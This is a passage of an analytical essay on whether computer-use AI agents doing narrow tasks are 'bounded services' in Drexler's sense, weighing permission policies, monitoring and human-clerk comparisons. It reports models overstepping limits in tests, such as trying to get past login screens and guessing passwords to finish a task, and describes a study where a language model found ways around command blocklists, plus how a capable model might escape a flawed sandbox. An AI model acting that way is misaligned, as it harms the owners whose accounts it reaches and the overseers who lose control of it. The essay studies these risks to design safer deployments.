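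That is very good for safety, but it gives up much of the convenience of using the GUI. Somebody has to describe each program's effects, find the routes to them and update the list when the program changes. If the console adds store credit as an alternative to refunds, the agent can't offer it until somebody adds a rule for it.

A developer could try to let an agent keep a broad range of actions by listing only what it must not do. Rashidi's survey describes a test of this approach on 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around the lists, and an automated system ran each one in a sandbox to see whether it worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Such lists are unreliable because there are too many ways to do the same thing in a terminal.

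One option between the two is to let the agent move freely around the screen while the system checks anything that changes records or leaves the machine. The shop can let the agent read any order, allow only a few listed changes, and send any others to the owner for approval. Permissions can also expire. PORTICO, another system in the survey, withdraws a permission as soon as the part of the job that needed it is finished.

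Models can also do much of the policy writing. CSAgent averaged about 150 policies per app in the Android test, which would be tedious for a person to write but manageable to review. A developer can do this work once for all of an app's users, so it is easiest to justify for popular programs and for jobs that a company repeats thousands of times, such as small refunds. It is hardest to justify for a single expense claim in an old portal, where a general-purpose GUI agent is most useful.

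## Whether a narrow task makes the agent a bounded service

Few people who hand an agent a single expense claim will write access rules for it first. Most will type the request, perhaps set a spending limit, and trust that a small task will have small effects. The case against trusting this can take the form of a short argument (an original formulation, not Drexler's or a critic's):

1. Through the interface, the agent can bring about effects far beyond its task.
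2. A resource bound limits what the agent consumes, not what it changes.
3. Nothing else bounds the agent's effects by default.
4. So a narrow task does not make the agent a bounded service.

The conclusion also requires that a bounded service have bounded effects. This premise is fair to Drexler, although his short definition mentions only a bounded result, resources and time. Under that definition alone, an agent that refunds the lamp and then deletes the price list has still delivered the result. But later in the 2019 book, Drexler describes ordinary objectives as also bounded in "scope of action, allocated resources, and permissible side-effects." His examples are software that drives particular cars on particular streets and systems that run cancer experiments in particular laboratories. He also says that a simple version of his model could assume bounded action spaces, while a deeper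 one would consider how to develop systems that have them.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of an agent in the shop owner's session but not of one whose login can only view orders. An agent's reach comes from the account and the software behind the screen, so the premise describes how people usually deploy these agents. Deployments may be getting broader. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing policies for AI agents, describes assistants such as Muse and Gemini Spark as general-purpose products. Such an assistant needs access to most of its user's accounts in advance because it might be given any task.

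The second premise holds for steps, time and computing, but it has exceptions, such as a prepaid card, where the money is both the resource and the effect. Drexler's later essay *The Open Agency Model* proposes dividing planning, decisions, action and review among separate systems. It contrasts a single agent, whose open-ended goals may lead it to seek power, with tasks that have time and budget limits. One commenter saw no reason why a single agent couldn't have the same limits. The commenter is right, and if even the most dangerous kind of agent can be limited to 15 minutes and five dollars, such limits don't make a system a service.

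The third premise is too strong, since products such as Claude Code make the user approve each program. But approving a mail program generally covers everything the agent can do in it, so it would be more accurate to say that the default limits allow much more than the task requires.

Training also keeps agents from doing most of what they could do. Whether this counts as a bound depends on what the word means. Let $E_{\text{ok}}$ be the set of effects that the owner is willing to risk for this task, including tolerable mistakes. In a strict sense, the agent is bounded if

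$$R(s_0) \subseteq E_{\text{ok}}$$

so that no sequence of available actions leads to anything worse. In a weaker sense, it is bounded if

$$P(\text{some effect outside } E_{\text{ok}}) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The numbered argument concerns the strict sense. Training doesn't help there, because it changes which actions the agent tends to choose and leaves the others available. Anyone who thinks a narrow task is enough has to rely on the weaker sense.

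### A translator that knows about everything

Drexler's best example for that side is machine translation. A good translation system needs to know about sport, chemistry, history and human motives, so developers train it on text about many subjects, but its task stays narrow. Drexler writes the task as a function from one string of text to another, and points out that nobody had to define translation formally, because the training data and the measure of success kept the system to that task.

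Drexler applies similar reasoning to agents that learn by exploring. Developers may train such agents to seek out new situations, because an agent guided only by the end goal has trouble learning a long sequence of steps. This training can produce broad, humanlike skills, but Drexler sees no reason why learning any number of bounded tasks would give an agent something like a person's life goals.

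Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, adds that models don't by default acquire a basic drive to preserve themselves or gather resources, because developers select them for doing tasks well, whereas evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction. He allows that models can learn such behaviour from human writing or from training that happens to encourage it. On this view, an agent told to refund the lamp makes the refund and stops. The page with the shop's bank details is one click away, but changing them wouldn't help with the refund.

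Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 only partly fit the idea that a narrow task makes an agent a bounded service. The model explored its permissions less than Opus 5 but still tried to get past login screens. A bounded goal limits the results an agent works towards but not the means it uses, and much of the recorded overreach involves the means. For example, an agent that guesses a password to finish a spreadsheet may have no aim beyond finishing it.

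*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more pessimistic argument that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents, whatever their engineers intended. The desktop tasks that rewarded password guessing illustrate how this could happen. But Sonnet 4.6 responded well to a prompt discouraging workarounds, so the tendency is easier to correct in some models than in others.

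The translation example also includes a limit that a desktop agent lacks. Extending Drexler's notation (the second line is not his) gives

$$\text{translator}: \text{text} \to \text{text}$$

$$\text{desktop agent}: \text{request} \times \text{state of the world} \to \text{state of the world}$$

Even a badly behaved translator can only produce bad text. The agent's output is a list of clicks, but the machine carries them out at once, so a run ends with changed files and accounts. The translator is limited by both its training and the form of its output, so the example can't show that training alone would be enough to keep a system bounded.

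Text can also cause harm, because people act on it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out that many drivers follow Google Maps, which changes the traffic and can make it worse. But each driver can still refuse a turn, whereas an agent's click takes effect without human review unless the harness pauses for approval.

### One model for every task

Drexler's 2019 book described another protection. He expected abilities far from a system's task to be "reliably absent", so a translation system wouldn't know how to operate a bank's website even if somebody connected it to one. Today's agents lack this protection because the general-purpose model that issues a refund for a lamp can also translate and write software.

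Drexler's own reasoning about optimisation helps explain why, once it takes in what AI companies optimise for (this extension is original analysis). His argument was about a system built for one task with benefit $B$. A company that sells one model for thousands of tasks maximises something closer to

$$V = \sum_k w_k B_k - \lambda C - \mu E$$

where $B_k$ is the benefit from task $k$ and $w_k$ is how much the company cares about it. Optimisation now removes an ability only if the ability isn't worth its cost across all the tasks together. Planning a route is useless for refunds but useful to delivery firms, so it stays. The shop chooses its narrow task later, with a sentence in a prompt, which removes none of the model's abilities. Drexler's comparison with a race car is still sound, but AI companies aren't building race cars.

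Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the services model with Drexler before Drexler's book came out, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed similar faculties, he argued, merging them into one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could pick up new tasks without retraining. Ngo also doubted that complex work divides neatly. To write the comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that job.

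Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also noted that many researchers expected to reach superhuman AI by training agents in simulated worlds, and argued that such agents wouldn't be bounded in Drexler's sense even if people used them as services. Anthropic's training on simulated desktops fits this description fairly well. Still, Ngo agreed that AI services could probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that was superhuman at nearly everything.

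After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler revisited the book and acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas language models had put broad abilities into a single system. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a unified general system would be needlessly complicated, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he also found that developers could easily give a general model a focused role through further training or a prompt. In his open agency essay, Drexler separates roles from the systems that fill them, and says that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles.

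*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post with a long discussion below it, examined how well Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model had held up. One side called GPT-4 "just a bounded service", though a highly general one. The other replied that OpenAI sold it as a service mostly for business reasons and that the trend was towards agents. The second side was right about the trend, since OpenAI now sells models that operate a desktop. But "bounded service" was a fair description of GPT-4 in a chat window, where it could only return text. A plain chat window would still limit a far more capable model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, to text.

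### Calls that all look alike

Drexler proposes restricting or monitoring the services that a system calls, which might work even if the system has broad abilities. He also describes how, if a system trains with access to an efficient outside service for some ability, optimisation should keep it from developing that ability internally. This would help because the system then has to call the service whenever it needs the ability, and the operator can see the call.

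Computer-use agents weaken the case that a narrow task makes an agent a bounded service. A general model already has most of the relevant abilities, so it can reason about chemistry without calling a chemistry service. Its actions in the outside world are also mostly clicks, whose coordinates don't show their purpose. An operator can store a screenshot with every click, but a person or another model then has to interpret all the screenshots.

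Watching effects instead, as CSAgent does, rescues much of the idea, but only for programs where somebody has worked out what the buttons do.

### Pressure to widen access

Gwern's main argument is about competition. Some people propose keeping AI systems as tools that only give advice, with humans carrying out the actions. Gwern expects systems that act for themselves to win, partly because the human is the slowest step. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed the process up by a factor of at most

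$$\frac{1}{h}$$

so a person who takes half the time limits the gain to a factor of two. This is a strong argument against approving every click. It is much weaker against approving only the few actions with serious consequences. Four prompts at eight seconds each would add 32 seconds to a 40-minute task, which makes $h$ about 1.3%, provided the user is there to answer.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what data to look at and use outside software, databases and the internet. An agent can also imitate a tool by taking no action except to communicate, so Gwern says it should never do worse than the tool, provided it has enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help.

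The same reasoning applies to interfaces, though Gwern doesn't extend it to them. A model with a desktop and a set of functions can do everything it could do with the functions alone, so a developer who measures only completed tasks will see little reason to remove the desktop. But that measure misses cases where the right action is to stop, such as when Anthropic's models reached login screens without credentials and didn't stop.

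*Tools want to become agents* reaches a related conclusion about systems that only make plans. If someone asks such a system for the best plan within the available money, energy and social power, the plan is likely to use the system itself, because it is one of the available resources and probably an unusually effective one. On a desktop, the available resources also include every signed-in account, so a request to finish the job efficiently gives the agent no reason to leave those accounts alone.

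### The same model in two deployments

Ngo worried that "service" was a fuzzy notion that might stop making sense for much more powerful AI. A clearer version treats boundedness as a property of a deployment, meaning the model plus its tools, accounts, network access and checks. *Agentic Services Computing* (2025) takes roughly this position, arguing that capability alone doesn't make something a service and that developers must put explicit boundaries around autonomous behaviour before they can reuse, monitor or audit it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The scaffold is the software that gives the model access to particular tools, and the shop can change it without changing the model.

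Drexler's emphasis has moved in this direction too. A figure in the 2019 book lists six ways to constrain an AI system from outside, such as restricting its information, compressing the model and training it as a specialist. All six concern what the system knows or how developers build and run it, not which accounts it may use. By 2025, Drexler wanted the systems that carry out tasks to have scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability." In a January 2026 essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares this with large human projects, which depend on authority, delegation, accountability and review, and don't require anyone to control what the workers think.

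By the strict definition, the refund agent with the capped function is a bounded service if the owner can accept 500 dollars of wrong refunds, but the same model doing the same task in the owner's console is not. The numbered argument's conclusion is therefore correct, but its first premise describes something the shop can change.

A commenter in the 2023 discussion gives the example of a robot performing heart surgery, which may have to keep going when something unexpected happens because stopping is more likely to kill the patient. The commenter suggests fixing such a robot in place instead of mounting its arms on a mobile base. The robot would have the same task and skill, and a failure could still kill the patient, but the robot couldn't leave the room and operate on other people.

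This position is hard to apply to tasks that need wide access, such as the expense claim. If an old portal offers only one kind of account, there may be no practical way to bound the agent and still file the claim.

A general assistant is harder still, because its owner can't specify $E_{\text{ok}}$ without knowing the task. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide from 2026, says that Drexler often locates safety more in the design of the whole system than in its components. But it also says that he writes little about the circumstances in which people would want agents. The owner could give the assistant new, narrower permissions for each task, but that takes more work than signing it in once.

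Whether a deployment appears bounded also depends on the model's capability. If a sandbox has a flaw, $R(s_0)$ already includes states outside the sandbox, but a weak model may never find the way out. A stronger model might, and the owner would then discover that the deployment had never been bounded. Drexler wrote in 2019 that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that a better understanding of risk would widen the range of designs known to be safe.

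### A clerk at the same screen

Google Cloud (2025) described 2025 as the year people began treating AI "like an actual employee." This suggests a good objection to the numbered argument. A human clerk at the shop owner's computer has the same screen, mouse and keyboard as the agent. Wages and hours limit what the clerk costs, but they don't limit what the clerk can change. If the argument is sound, the clerk isn't a bounded service either, yet shops employ clerks without much trouble.

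Strictly speaking, the clerk isn't bounded. Shops rely on other limits, which make serious harm less likely or smaller. The table lists four of these limits and, like the rest of this comparison, is original analysis.

| Limit on a clerk | Agent in the owner's session | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the clerk has a separate login | Acts as the owner, and the logs name the owner | Give the agent its own account |
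| Liability: the clerk can lose a job or end up in court | Has no job or savings to lose | Make a person responsible for each agent |
| Divided duties: a manager approves large refunds | Has the manager's powers too | Enforce a second approval on the server |
| Speed: the clerk handles perhaps 50 refunds a day | May handle 1,000 | Cap the number and total value of refunds per day |

Liability is the hardest to replace. A clerk who finds a locked screen knows that guessing the password could get them fired, so most would phone the owner. The law can push the people who make or deploy an agent to train it better or reduce its access, but this doesn't give the agent itself a reason to stop in the middle of a task.

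Dividing duties helps catch errors only if the second party makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a clerk and a manager each miss 10% of wrong refunds. If their errors are independent, 1% get past both. If the shop replaces them with two copies of one model that miss the same 10%, all of those refunds get through. Drexler's open agency model allows one kind of model to fill every role, but his case for trusting the arrangement relies on diverse critics and monitors. The commenter who discussed the surgical robot suggests using a checker from a different company, such as a Google model to check GPT-4.

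Speed matters even if an agent is as careful as a person. If both make a serious mistake in one refund in 1,000, the clerk makes one about every 20 working days and the agent makes one a day. The agent's mistakes may also be more alike. A clerk who misreads a redesigned page will probably find out when the first customer complains, but by then an agent could have misread it several hundred times. A daily cap on refunds would limit these repeated mistakes, as would stopping the agent whenever the console changes.

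An agent also has some advantages over a human clerk. Drexler argues that AI systems can be more stable, transparent and steerable than people, who bring their own agendas and ambitions to work. An agent has no obvious financial motive to steal from the shop. The shop can also test an agent more than a clerk would tolerate, running it through a thousand invented refunds before it handles a real one and again after every upgrade.
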